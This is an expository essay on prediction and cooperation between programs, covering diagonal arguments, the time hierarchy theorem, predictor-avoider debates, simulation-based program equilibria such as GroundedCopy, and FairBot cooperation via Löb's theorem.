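In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns generalized this into what is now called the time hierarchy theorem. In its modern form, for any suitable time limit *T* that grows with the input length *n*, there is a yes-or-no problem that some machine can solve in about *T*·log *T* steps but that no machine can solve in substantially fewer than *T*. For instance, some problems take more than *n* steps but at most about *n*².

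To prove this, imagine a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each entry is the answer the row's program gives within *T* steps when its input is the column's text. A new program takes the text of program *k*, runs program *k* on that text for up to *T* steps, and gives the opposite answer. It disagrees with program 1 in the first column, with program 2 in the second, and so on down the diagonal, so it differs from every program in the table. The factor of log *T* comes from the overhead of using a single machine to simulate all the others. Contrarian avoids this overhead because it has to contradict only one predictor, whose code it contains.

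Now suppose Predictor and Contrarian have the same budget of 1,000,000 steps. If Predictor answers within 999,000 steps, Contrarian has time to reverse the answer. If Predictor uses all 1,000,000 steps, Contrarian runs out of time and takes some default action, which Predictor may have predicted correctly. So a predictor that was never wrong about agents with its own budget would have to use almost all of that budget on any agent built to consult and defy it.

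### How complex a good predictor must be

Power can also mean the length of an agent's program rather than its running time. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg gives predictors unlimited time and memory and asks how complex they must be. A predictor is given the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many errors. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and Legg measures the complexity of predictors in the same way.

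For any predictor of binary sequences, one can construct a sequence it always gets wrong by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite digit. A program that prints this sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short routine for reversing its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the routine takes 100 symbols, a predictor of 1,000 symbols fails on some sequence of complexity 1,100 or less. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 2,000 must therefore have at least about 1,900 symbols.

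Legg shows that this bound is nearly exact. A predictor only slightly longer than *n* symbols can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It stores the number of programs of length up to *n* that print endless sequences. It runs all programs of length up to *n* in parallel until that many have printed enough digits, then predicts the next digit using one that agrees with the digits seen so far. Randomising would not let a predictor escape the bound, because the next digit of the opposing sequence can always be the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability.

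These results concern worst cases. A predictor that always answers 0 learns every sequence that eventually consists only of 0s, however complex its beginning. Legg also describes a single short predictor that learns any sequence for which some program can print the *n*th digit in fewer than 2^*n* steps once *n* is large enough. It runs every program of length up to *n* for 2^(*n*+1) steps each. Greater running time can thus make up for a shorter program, but an agent with the same time limit as its opponent does not have that option.

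The program that prints Legg's sequence can calculate the predictor's output without observing it, so keeping that output secret doesn't help the predictor.

### Predicting one's own decision

Two agents that predict each other must also predict themselves, at least indirectly, because what A expects from B depends on what B expects from A. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the diagonal argument to this case, using "deciders" that take the description of a problem and return yes, no or nothing. No general method can determine whether a decider without a deadline will reach a decision, let alone which one. Lloyd also considers deciders with a deadline, after which giving no answer counts as no, such as a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee by a certain time. A general method can predict their decisions, but it sometimes takes longer than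 the decider itself.

Lloyd then lets deciders simulate other deciders and answer questions about them. A decider cannot always answer questions about its own future decisions within the time those decisions take. He suggests that people feel free because they cannot in general know what they will decide until they have worked through the decision. The argument holds whether or not the laws of physics are deterministic.

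Lloyd presents his proofs as sketches. The proof for decisions with a deadline leaves out the short time needed to copy the input and reverse the answer, and a careful proof that includes it gives a somewhat weaker bound. He also overstates his results when he writes that nobody can take a short cut through a decision process, and that predicting our decisions takes on average at least as much computation as making them. The theorems show only that any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decision process or fail. They don't establish how long prediction takes on average or for any particular decision.

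Lloyd gives a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu at length and always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew all along what he would order.

### The agent who defies prediction

Philosophers had argued about contrary human agents decades earlier. Scriven's 1965 article describes a chooser who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about the difference between the best and worst available options. Such a person can easily defy an announced prediction. The usual reply is that the predictor should keep the prediction secret.

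Scriven argues that keeping the prediction secret is not enough if the chooser knows all of the predictor's data and can work out its consequences before choosing. If the data implied that the chooser would turn left, the chooser would work this out and turn right. So the data must either imply something false or fail to imply any particular choice. He considers the objection that a third person watching both could predict everything. That works only if the chooser is not also trying to defy the third person, or does not know what the third person knows. A chooser with *n* options can defy at most *n* − 1 predictors at once, since *n* predictors could name every option between them. Scriven concludes that determinism does not imply predictability, even in principle.

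*Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a 1966 paper by the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, identifies a gap in Scriven's proof. The proof needs both the predictor and the chooser, whom the paper calls the avoider, to finish their calculations. But the more calculation either one does, the more the other needs. For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough time to finish, and for any predictor, there could be such an avoider, but it does not follow that there could be a pair in which both have enough time. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider cannot learn the prediction in time to defy it, and the prediction is correct. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess.

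Suppose each agent needs one step to simulate each step of the other, plus 1,000 steps of its own. An avoider with 1,001,000 steps can defy a predictor that answers after 1,000,000. But a predictor with 1,002,000 steps can simulate this avoider to its deadline and predict it correctly. An avoider with 1,003,000 steps can defy that predictor in turn. This pattern continues without end, and at each stage the agent with 1,000 more steps succeeds.

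Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both could finish. The running-time inequalities for mutual simulation prove that they cannot both finish if each has to run the other in full. The diagonal argument extends this result to predictors that use other methods. Suppose a predictor is right whenever it finishes, and an avoider tries to do the opposite of what it predicts. If the predictor finishes, the avoider cannot finish in time, because it would then make the prediction wrong.

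This defeats the claim that there is some possible avoider that no possible predictor can predict. Scriven could rescue that claim by giving the avoider unlimited time, but Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor might then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever stop. In a note, they accept the weaker claim that for every possible predictor, there is some avoider it cannot predict. Scriven partly anticipates this when he compares his result to Gödel's theorem. He says that each increase in the predictor's knowledge leaves some new predictions impossible, just as strengthening a formal system always leaves some new formula unprovable. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the weaker claim should be called "essential unpredictability".

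The reply about time does not work when predictions are made public. Rummens and Cuypers (2010) consider a predictor that must announce its prediction at a set time, before the other party acts. The other party can then make the prediction false without calculating anything, if it is disposed to do the opposite of what it hears. No announcement can be correct, so even infinite computing power would not help the predictor. If the other party instead does whatever it hears, every announcement comes true.

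Rummens and Cuypers distinguish such a predictor, which is part of the world it predicts, from an observer outside the universe. The outside observer could predict everything in a deterministic world, including the false announcement, because its predictions would not affect that world. They find a similar distinction in Karl Popper's work of 1950. Scriven notes that Popper derived limits on prediction from the fact that a predicting computer is a physical system. From 1960 onwards, Donald MacKay instead asked whether a person could accept a prediction of their own choice as true before making that choice.

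### Rock, paper, scissors

A similar argument took place in November 2025 on the online forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, in *Diagonalization* (2025), calls one agent strictly more competent than another if it can predict with little effort everything the other will do, including how the other will react to being predicted. He originally claimed that if one agent can predict another, the second cannot predict the first. Suppose A and B are playing rock, paper, scissors. A predicts that B will play rock, so A plays paper. But B predicts paper and plays scissors, which contradicts A's prediction.

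The argument is valid for these two agents. If we number rock, paper and scissors 0, 1 and 2, each agent plays the number after the one it predicts, with 0 following 2. If both predictions are correct, the agents' moves *a* and *b* satisfy *a* = *b* + 1 and *b* = *a* + 1, so *a* = *a* + 2, which has no solution modulo 3.

Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments that the problem arises only if one agent acts contrary to what the other would have predicted. Otherwise, he suggested, agents may be able to reason about each other without a regress. An agent may even benefit from being predictable to a weaker one, as in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone.

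Nesov is right that Habryka's original claim was too broad. Two agents that always cooperate can predict each other perfectly, and so can two copiers that both expect cooperation. Habryka accepted the point and restricted the claim to adversarial zero-sum games without Nash equilibria. He added that in games with equilibria, two agents that predict and exploit each other must end up in one. But rock, paper, scissors has a Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses each option with probability one third. Habryka's example therefore shows that the players cannot both predict definite actions, though both can still predict the odds. By Nash's theorem, every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in which the players can predict each other's odds.

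Nesov's reply also needs some care. A contrary agent does not always cause trouble, as the table of response rules shows. An agent that does the opposite of what it expects has a fixed point with an agent that always takes the same action, and two with another agent like itself. With three actions, there can be a contradiction even if neither agent's rule is contrary to every prediction:

| Predicted action of the other | A's response | B's response |
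|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

A plays 3 if it predicts that B will play 3, and B plays 1 if it predicts that A will play 1. Yet A and B cannot both predict correctly, because whichever action A plays, B's response would lead A to play a different one. If A plays 1, B responds with 1, and A responds to that with 2. If A plays 2, B responds with 3, and A responds with 3. If A plays 3, B responds with 2, and A responds with 1.

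Elsewhere in the comments, Nesov describes the contrary element more generally, as a rule for choosing actions based on beliefs that has no fixed point when the beliefs are about those same actions. Under this definition he is right for any number of actions, but the two agents' rules may be contrary only in combination.

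## Does simulation work if it is cut short or runs in one direction only?

### A fixed depth limit

The simplest way to fix Copy is to add a counter. Let Copy₀ cooperate with everyone, and let each later program Copyₖ run the opponent on the text of Copyₖ₋₁ and return the resulting action. If both players submit Copy₃, six nested calls lead to a run of Copy₀, which cooperates, and every call above it returns the same action.

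If Copy₀ defected instead, both players would defect. The higher levels only pass the bottom action upwards, so Copy₀'s arbitrary default determines what both players do.

An opponent can also exploit the counter. The opponent receives the text of Copy₂ in the simulation and the text of Copy₃ in the real game. A program that cooperates with Copy₂ and defects against Copy₃ earns 3 and leaves Copy₃ with −1. Raising the limit does not help, because the opponent can exploit the new number in the same way.

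Hiding the counter does not help either. Kovarik and colleagues consider a device that simulates a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents and shows both of them the result before they act for real. The simulated agents have no such device. An agent that sees a simulation therefore knows that it is real and that nobody will respond to its choice, so it does best by defecting whatever the simulation showed. A device that always runs three nested simulations has the same flaw, because only the real agents see three. If a device always simulates to a fixed depth, whatever that depth is, both agents defect as they would in the original game.

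### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaces the counter with a random stop. Later papers call his program εGroundedFairBot. We can call it GroundedCopy, because it is Copy with one line added:

```
GroundedCopy(opponent):
    with probability ε:  cooperate
    otherwise:           run opponent on GroundedCopy's own text
                         and return its action
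```

Unlike Copy, GroundedCopy draws fresh random numbers at each call, so an inner call can be shorter than the call that started it.

If ε = 0.1 and both players submit GroundedCopy, each player's program starts a chain of simulations that has a 10% chance of ending at every call. The chance of exactly *n* simulations is 0.9^*n* × 0.1, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε = 9. The last run in the chain cooperates without simulating anything, the run above copies it, and so on to the top. Both players therefore always cooperate, and each earns 2.

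To see whether a player could gain by switching, suppose the opponent's program cooperates against GroundedCopy with probability *p*. GroundedCopy then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so the opponent expects

3*q* − *p* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

With ε = 0.1 this is 0.3 + 1.7*p*, which rises from 0.3 for a program that always defects to 2 for one that always cooperates. Full cooperation is the best reply whenever ε is below 2/3, so two copies of GroundedCopy form a program equilibrium. Above 2/3, GroundedCopy responds to its opponent so rarely that the opponent does better by defecting.

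This calculation applies to every opponent that halts, however complicated. The trick that worked against Copy₃ fails here because the opponent receives the same text in the simulation as in the real game, so it is equally likely to cooperate in both.

GroundedCopy also avoids CliqueBot's fragility. It responds only to what the opponent does, so extra spaces in the code or a different value of ε do not affect whether two such programs cooperate. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that it also cooperates with some programs that rely on proofs. Cooperation fails with a stricter proof-based program, which requires its partner to defect against unconditional defectors with very high probability. GroundedCopy does not meet this requirement because it has an ε chance of cooperating immediately.

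A smaller ε makes GroundedCopy safer but slower:

| ε | Average number of nested simulations | GroundedCopy's payoff against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | −0.01 |

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long running times as a weakness of the program. With ε = 0.1, about one chain in 100 has 44 or more simulations. A computer that can hold only 50 simulations would run out of room in about one chain in 200.

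These figures also depend on a simulated program running as fast as one run directly. If each run takes *c* steps to simulate each step of the run inside it, a chain of *n* simulations takes on the order of *c*^*n* steps. The average running time is then finite only if *c*(1 − ε) is below 1. With ε = 0.1, even *c* = 1.2 would make the average infinite, although every chain still ends. Avoiding this requires a programming language with an instruction that runs another program directly, which Cooper and colleagues assume.

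Another complaint is that GroundedCopy cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, when defecting would earn 3. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) covers both this complaint and the program's efficiency.

GroundedCopy resembles tit-for-tat, with immediate cooperation as the opening move and the simulated action in place of the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld turns other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way. With probability ε, the program makes the strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and responds as the strategy would to that action. This method works only for strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move, because the simulation provides only one action.

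### Three or more players

In a three-player game, the obvious extension is to simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each call then starts 2 − 2ε new calls on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the average number of calls ten levels down is 1.8^10, or about 357.

The program may never finish. Let *f* be the probability that a call eventually returns. It returns if it stops at once, or if it starts two calls and both return, so

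*f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*².

The two solutions are *f* = 1 and *f* = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below one half, the smaller solution is the correct one, so with ε = 0.1 the program returns an action in only one game out of nine. When ε is exactly one half, the program always returns an action, but its average running time is infinite.

Raising ε above one half solves this problem but can make the punishment for defecting too weak to deter it. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including herself, and each defector keeps 2 for herself. A player therefore gains 1 directly by defecting. Suppose each program simulates both of the others and defects if it sees either of them defect. If one player always defects, each of the others defects with probability 1 − ε, so the constant defector loses 2(1 − ε) in total. This loss deters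 her only if ε is at most one half, but the programs are sure to stop only if ε is at least one half.

In this game there is a way out, which is to simulate one of the other players, chosen at random. Each call then starts at most one new call, so the chain ends. If one player defects, each of the others defects with probability *p*, where

*p* = (1 − ε)/2 + *p*(1 − ε)/2.

The first term covers simulating the defector directly, and the second covers simulating the third player, who may have seen the defection. The solution is *p* = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). When ε = 0.1, *p* is about 0.82, and the defector gains 1 and loses about 1.64. Defection brings no net gain as long as ε is at most one third.

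The method fails when the players need to know who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 to everyone and taking 8 for themselves, so defecting gains the defector 5. Player 1 can only move 3 from one of them to the other. If player 2 defects, player 3 can defect in response and player 1 can take 3 from player 2. Each punishment makes player 2 lose 3, so it takes both to outweigh the gain of 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may be responding to a defection by player 3. Player 1 then doesn't know whom to punish, and no choice of simulation probabilities solves the problem.

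### Sharing random numbers

The number of calls grows rapidly because each simulated program independently determines whether to simulate further. Cooper and colleagues prevent this growth by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. This count, *T*, is the program's position in an imaginary repeated game. If *T* is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence.

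Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 has two numbers before it, so *T* = 2. Each program runs all the programs on the sequence that begins 0.35, 0.04, where *T* = 1, and on the one that begins 0.04, where *T* = 0. The programs with *T* = 0 act without observing anything, those with *T* = 1 observe what happened at *T* = 0, and the real programs observe both rounds. No chain of calls can be longer than *T*, however many players there are. A simulated program cannot detect that it is simulated, because its sequence contains no trace of the numbers its caller removed.

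A direct implementation repeats a lot of work. With three players, a program at position *T* makes 4^*T* − 1 simulation calls, counting the calls inside other calls. At *T* = 9 that is 262,143 calls, but only 27 are distinct, one for each of three programs at each of nine positions. If the programs store each result and reuse it, their average running time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

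The result is a folk theorem, a statement that almost any reasonable outcome can occur in some equilibrium. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the players can achieve a set of average payoffs by coordinating their actions, and those payoffs give each player more than their minimax value, then some equilibrium of these programs yields those payoffs for a small enough ε. Tennenholtz proved a similar theorem in 2004 for programs that compare texts, as CliqueBot does.

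The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax value is 0. The players could agree to both cooperate half the time and let player 2 defect alone the other half, which gives player 1 an average of 0.5 and player 2 an average of 2.5. Programs that punish any departure from this agreement can also be in equilibrium.

### Without shared random numbers

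Programs can use the same method when each has its own random sequence. Each program works out its own position and runs the others on shortened versions of its own sequence. These programs still halt, but the real programs are now usually at different positions, so one may detect a defection that another does not.

Some games do not require shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without them for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one such game, since a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. Another is the game in which player 1 moves money between the other two. In that game, a defection is profitable only if the others miss it too often, and cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is below one sixth.

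In their example of a game where it does matter, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. Up to two defectors can take 14 each, with priority to the lowest-numbered pirates, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce an equal split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. A single lawyer has no effect on a defector. With shared random numbers, cooperation by all three is an equilibrium, because the other two can detect a defection together and both hire lawyers.

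Without shared random numbers, programs that interact only by simulating each other cannot guarantee this outcome in equilibrium. The proof also assumes that a program does not punish others by refusing to halt. Each program has a random simulation depth, which is the length of its longest chain of simulations. Let *t* be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that he defects whenever his depth is at least *t*. The other pirates can detect this only when their own depth is at least *t* + 1.

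If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever he defects, for an average of at least 10.5. So they must hire lawyers. Pirate 1 gains 4 whenever he defects and at least one of them fails to hire, and loses 1 whenever both hire. Suppose pirate 3 always hires and pirate 2 hires with probability *x*. If pirate 1 defects with probability exactly 3/4, deterring him requires

4 × 3/4 × (1 − *x*) ≤ *x*,

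so *x* must be at least 3/4. It must be higher still if pirate 1 defects more often. Pirate 2 must therefore reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect at depths of *t* + 1 and above, and deterring him would require pirate 1 to reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of *t*. Someone always defects at depths that the others do not reach often enough.

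### Simulating the whole game together

Kovarik and colleagues remove the mismatch by having the agents watch a single simulation together. Their device simulates the agents' entire situation, including the device itself. At each level, it stops with probability ε, and the agents there must act without seeing anything. Otherwise, it runs another simulation, and the agents see the results of all the simulations nested below them before they act. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

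This is equivalent to a repeated game. The deepest simulation starts last but finishes first, so it corresponds to round one, and the real decision corresponds to the final round. The chance that the real agents see exactly *k* simulations is (1 − ε)^*k*·ε. In an ordinary repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, the players reach round *k* + 1 with probability (1 − ε)^*k*. Multiplying all payoffs by ε, to put them on the scale of a single round, gives round *k* + 1 the same weight of (1 − ε)^*k*·ε. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, and the folk theorem for repeated games also applies here, with any number of players.

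For example, suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any of the nested simulations. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability ε. If it cooperates, its expected payoff is 2. If it defects, it gets 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents at every higher level will defect and the real payoff will be 0. Its expected payoff from defecting is therefore 3ε, or 0.03 when ε = 0.01. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if ε is no more than 2/3, the same threshold as for GroundedCopy.

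Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma breaks down if the agents know the maximum number of simulations, even if the device sometimes stops sooner. Suppose the device runs at most three simulations and goes on to each one with probability 0.8. The real agents then see zero, one, two or three simulations with probabilities 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. Agents that see three know that they are real, so they defect. Agents that see two therefore can't influence anyone's choice by cooperating, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies to agents that see one or none. Every computer has some limit, so agents can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if they are uncertain what that limit is. Benoit and Krishna showed in 1985 that in some other games even a fixed number of rounds can support cooperation.

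An agent that may be in a simulation has to decide how likely this is, and philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs. The best-known test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, without remembering any earlier awakening. Kovarik and colleagues argue that the disagreement has little effect here, because by the time an agent acts, it has seen how many simulations lie below it, and only one point in the nested structure has that number. Two of the three main methods of assigning beliefs then agree that the agent is *n* levels below reality with probability (1 − ε)^*n*·ε. The third gives odd answers even in ordinary repeated games.

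A more practical objection is that agents might tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues give a case where they could not. Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does, and authorize a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on each one's behalf. They send her programs that take a list of earlier donations and return a number. Barring security flaws, nothing in the input shows whether Cecile will act on the output. If the programs had to make the payments themselves from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems, which is much harder.

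Joint simulation also allows the unfair outcomes that the folk theorem permits. For example, one agent could demand to defect alone whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to use the device only if they all agree to, and so only if they all expect to gain. This would rule out outcomes that leave any player worse off than in the original game, but some players could still gain much more than others.

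### Simulating in one direction

If only one agent simulates the other, there is no regress. By the running-time argument, even an agent with the same budget as its opponent can simulate it if the opponent stops early enough.

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the simulator does better to run two simulations than one. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either keeps everything or returns $4. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated program returns $4. A program that returns $4 with probability *f* receives the money with probability *f* and then keeps an average of 6 − 4*f* dollars. Player 2 therefore expects *f*(6 − 4*f*), which is highest at *f* = 3/4, where it is $2.25. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player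 2 expects *f*²(6 − 4*f*). This is highest at *f* = 1, where it is $2, so player 2 does best by always returning $4.

Those simulations are free and only show what the program might do. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study a simulator who pays a price and learns exactly what the other will do, including the result of any random draw. In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble would defect too often for Alice to trust it, so she walks out. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system first, and trusts it only if it is going to cooperate. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

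| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Alice cannot simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, so she would trust blindly to save the $7,000, and Bobble would then defect. There is an equilibrium in which both randomise. If Bobble defects with probability *d*, simulating saves Alice an expected $100,000 × *d*, which equals the price of simulating when *d* = 0.07. If Alice trusts blindly with probability *b*, Bobble expects $25,000 from cooperating and $150,000 × *b* from defecting, which are equal when *b* = 1/6. So Alice simulates five times out of six, and Bobble cooperates 93% of the time. Alice expects $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

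If the price fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs do not depend on the price. But Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice's expected payoff would be $23,750. At prices above $20,000, she would do better to walk out. At every price there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble nearly always defects and Alice walks out without simulating, so simulation makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it.

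Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle. More exactly, suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could openly commit to a definite action. Then, except in some games with tied payoffs, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that is better for both, as long as simulating subtracts little enough from the simulator's payoff.

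In other games simulation helps only one side. In matching pennies, a matcher who can pay less than 1 to learn the other's choice wins every time, at the mismatcher's expense. The simulator can also lose from having the option. Consider this game, where the row player can simulate the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the only equilibrium is Down and Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the column player expects the row player to simulate her, she can choose Right. The row player's best response is then Up, which gives the row player 1 and the column player 2. Simulation can therefore leave the simulator worse off, even when it is free and voluntary.

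Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second keeps the money in an account with a four-letter password, which the first could try to guess. A correct guess would raise the first person's payoff to 200 and lower the second's to −10, but a wrong one would send the first person to prison, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess would almost certainly fail, and the two can safely work together. If the first person could cheaply simulate the second's choice of password, he would steal the money. The second would foresee this and refuse to start the business.

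### Learning only the odds

The Bobble example assumes that Alice can predict even the system's random draws. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so the simulator learns only the probability of each action. In its example, Alice deals with a robot that Bob chooses. If she trusts it, she and Bob each get 20 when it cooperates, and she loses 100 to Bob when it defects. Simulating the robot costs her 2.

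With this weaker kind of simulation, cooperation fails. If the robot cooperates with probability *x*, Alice expects 120*x* − 100 from trusting it, which is at least 0 as long as *x* is at least 5/6, or about 83.3%. To recover the simulation cost of 2, she would need a robot that cooperates at least 85% of the time. But once she has paid, she will trust any robot that reaches 5/6, so Bob has no reason to offer more. Alice therefore cannot recover the cost, and she does not simulate. The only equilibrium outcome is for her to walk out, as in the game without simulation.

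More generally, when the simulated player sees the simulator's action before responding, this kind of simulation cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players. The theorem assumes that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both. The simulated player can tailor its responses so that the simulator gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she gains nothing to offset the payoff she loses by simulating.

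Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can partially trust the robot without its knowing. Suppose that under partial trust each gets 10 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses 25 to Bob if it defects. Partial trust then gives Alice 35*x* − 25, which exceeds the 120*x* − 100 she gets from full trust when *x* is below 75/85, or about 88.2%. If the robot's rate of cooperation falls below this, Alice will switch to partial trust, which is worse for Bob. He therefore does best to show her a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time, and trusting it is worth 5.9 to Alice.

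Bob can also choose between robots at random. Alice can discover this choice by simulating, unlike the robot's own random draws. In equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. Alice's expected payoff is about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2, so both gain.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues find a similar benefit in some games where players must coordinate on a project and trust each other to carry it out. They also prove that deciding whether simulation helps is NP-hard in general, so no method is likely to answer the question quickly for every large game.

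Knowing less can even be an advantage. If the person who wants to steal the business profits learns only the odds, a randomly generated password stays safe. The two can then work together, and the simulator may still learn enough about the other's behavior to trust them.

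## Can an agent prove what another will do without running it?

### A program that searches for a proof

Instead of running its opponent, as GroundedCopy does, an agent can try to prove from the opponent's text what it will do. The following program relies entirely on proofs:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    go through every proof of at most k characters
    if one proves that opponent cooperates with FairBot:  cooperate
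    otherwise:                                            defect
```

Barasz and colleagues call this program FairBot, and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The number *k* is its proof budget.

FairBot's proofs belong to a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Any text, including a program's source code, can be encoded as a number, so Peano Arithmetic can express statements about what programs do. Checking a proof is mechanical, and only finitely many texts have *k* characters or fewer, so FairBot always stops.

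FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot unless *k* is very small, because there is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. DefectBot always defects. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against DefectBot whatever FairBot's budget.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself if *k* is large enough, but this is harder to see. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and nothing in the code allows either to go first, so it seems that both searches should run to the limit and both programs should defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either gave the wrong answer at first, as he had, or gave an invalid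 argument for the right one.

### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □*p* stand for "there is a proof of *p*", and let ⊢ stand for "the system proves". Löb's theorem is that

if ⊢ □*p* → *p*, then ⊢ *p*.

In words, if the system proves that *p* is true if provable, then it proves *p*.

This is surprising because "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true" looks harmless for any *p*. Critch's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Someone who has no idea whether it is true might still want to claim that it is true if it is provable. But if the system could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system can therefore prove "if provable, then true" only for statements that it can prove anyway.

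The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Logic has a counterpart of the recursion theorem, called the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence *s* that is provably equivalent to "if *s* is provable, then *p*". Suppose the system proves □*p* → *p*. Then:

1. If *s* has a proof, so does the equivalent statement □*s* → *p*.
2. If *s* has a proof, the system can verify that proof, so □*s* has a proof too.
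3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of *p*. So □*s* → □*p*, and the system can prove this by going through the same reasoning.
4. Since the system also proves □*p* → *p*, it proves □*s* → *p*.
5. That statement is equivalent to *s*, so the system has proved *s*.
6. It can verify this proof, so it proves □*s*, and by step 4 it proves *p*.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose for now that proofs can be any length. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Each program is written to cooperate if there is a proof that the other does, so □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.

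If "*A* and *B*" is provable, then *A* is provable and *B* is provable, so *B* and *A* are both true. The system can prove this from the code alone, so

⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).

By Löb's theorem, the system proves "*A* and *B*", so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

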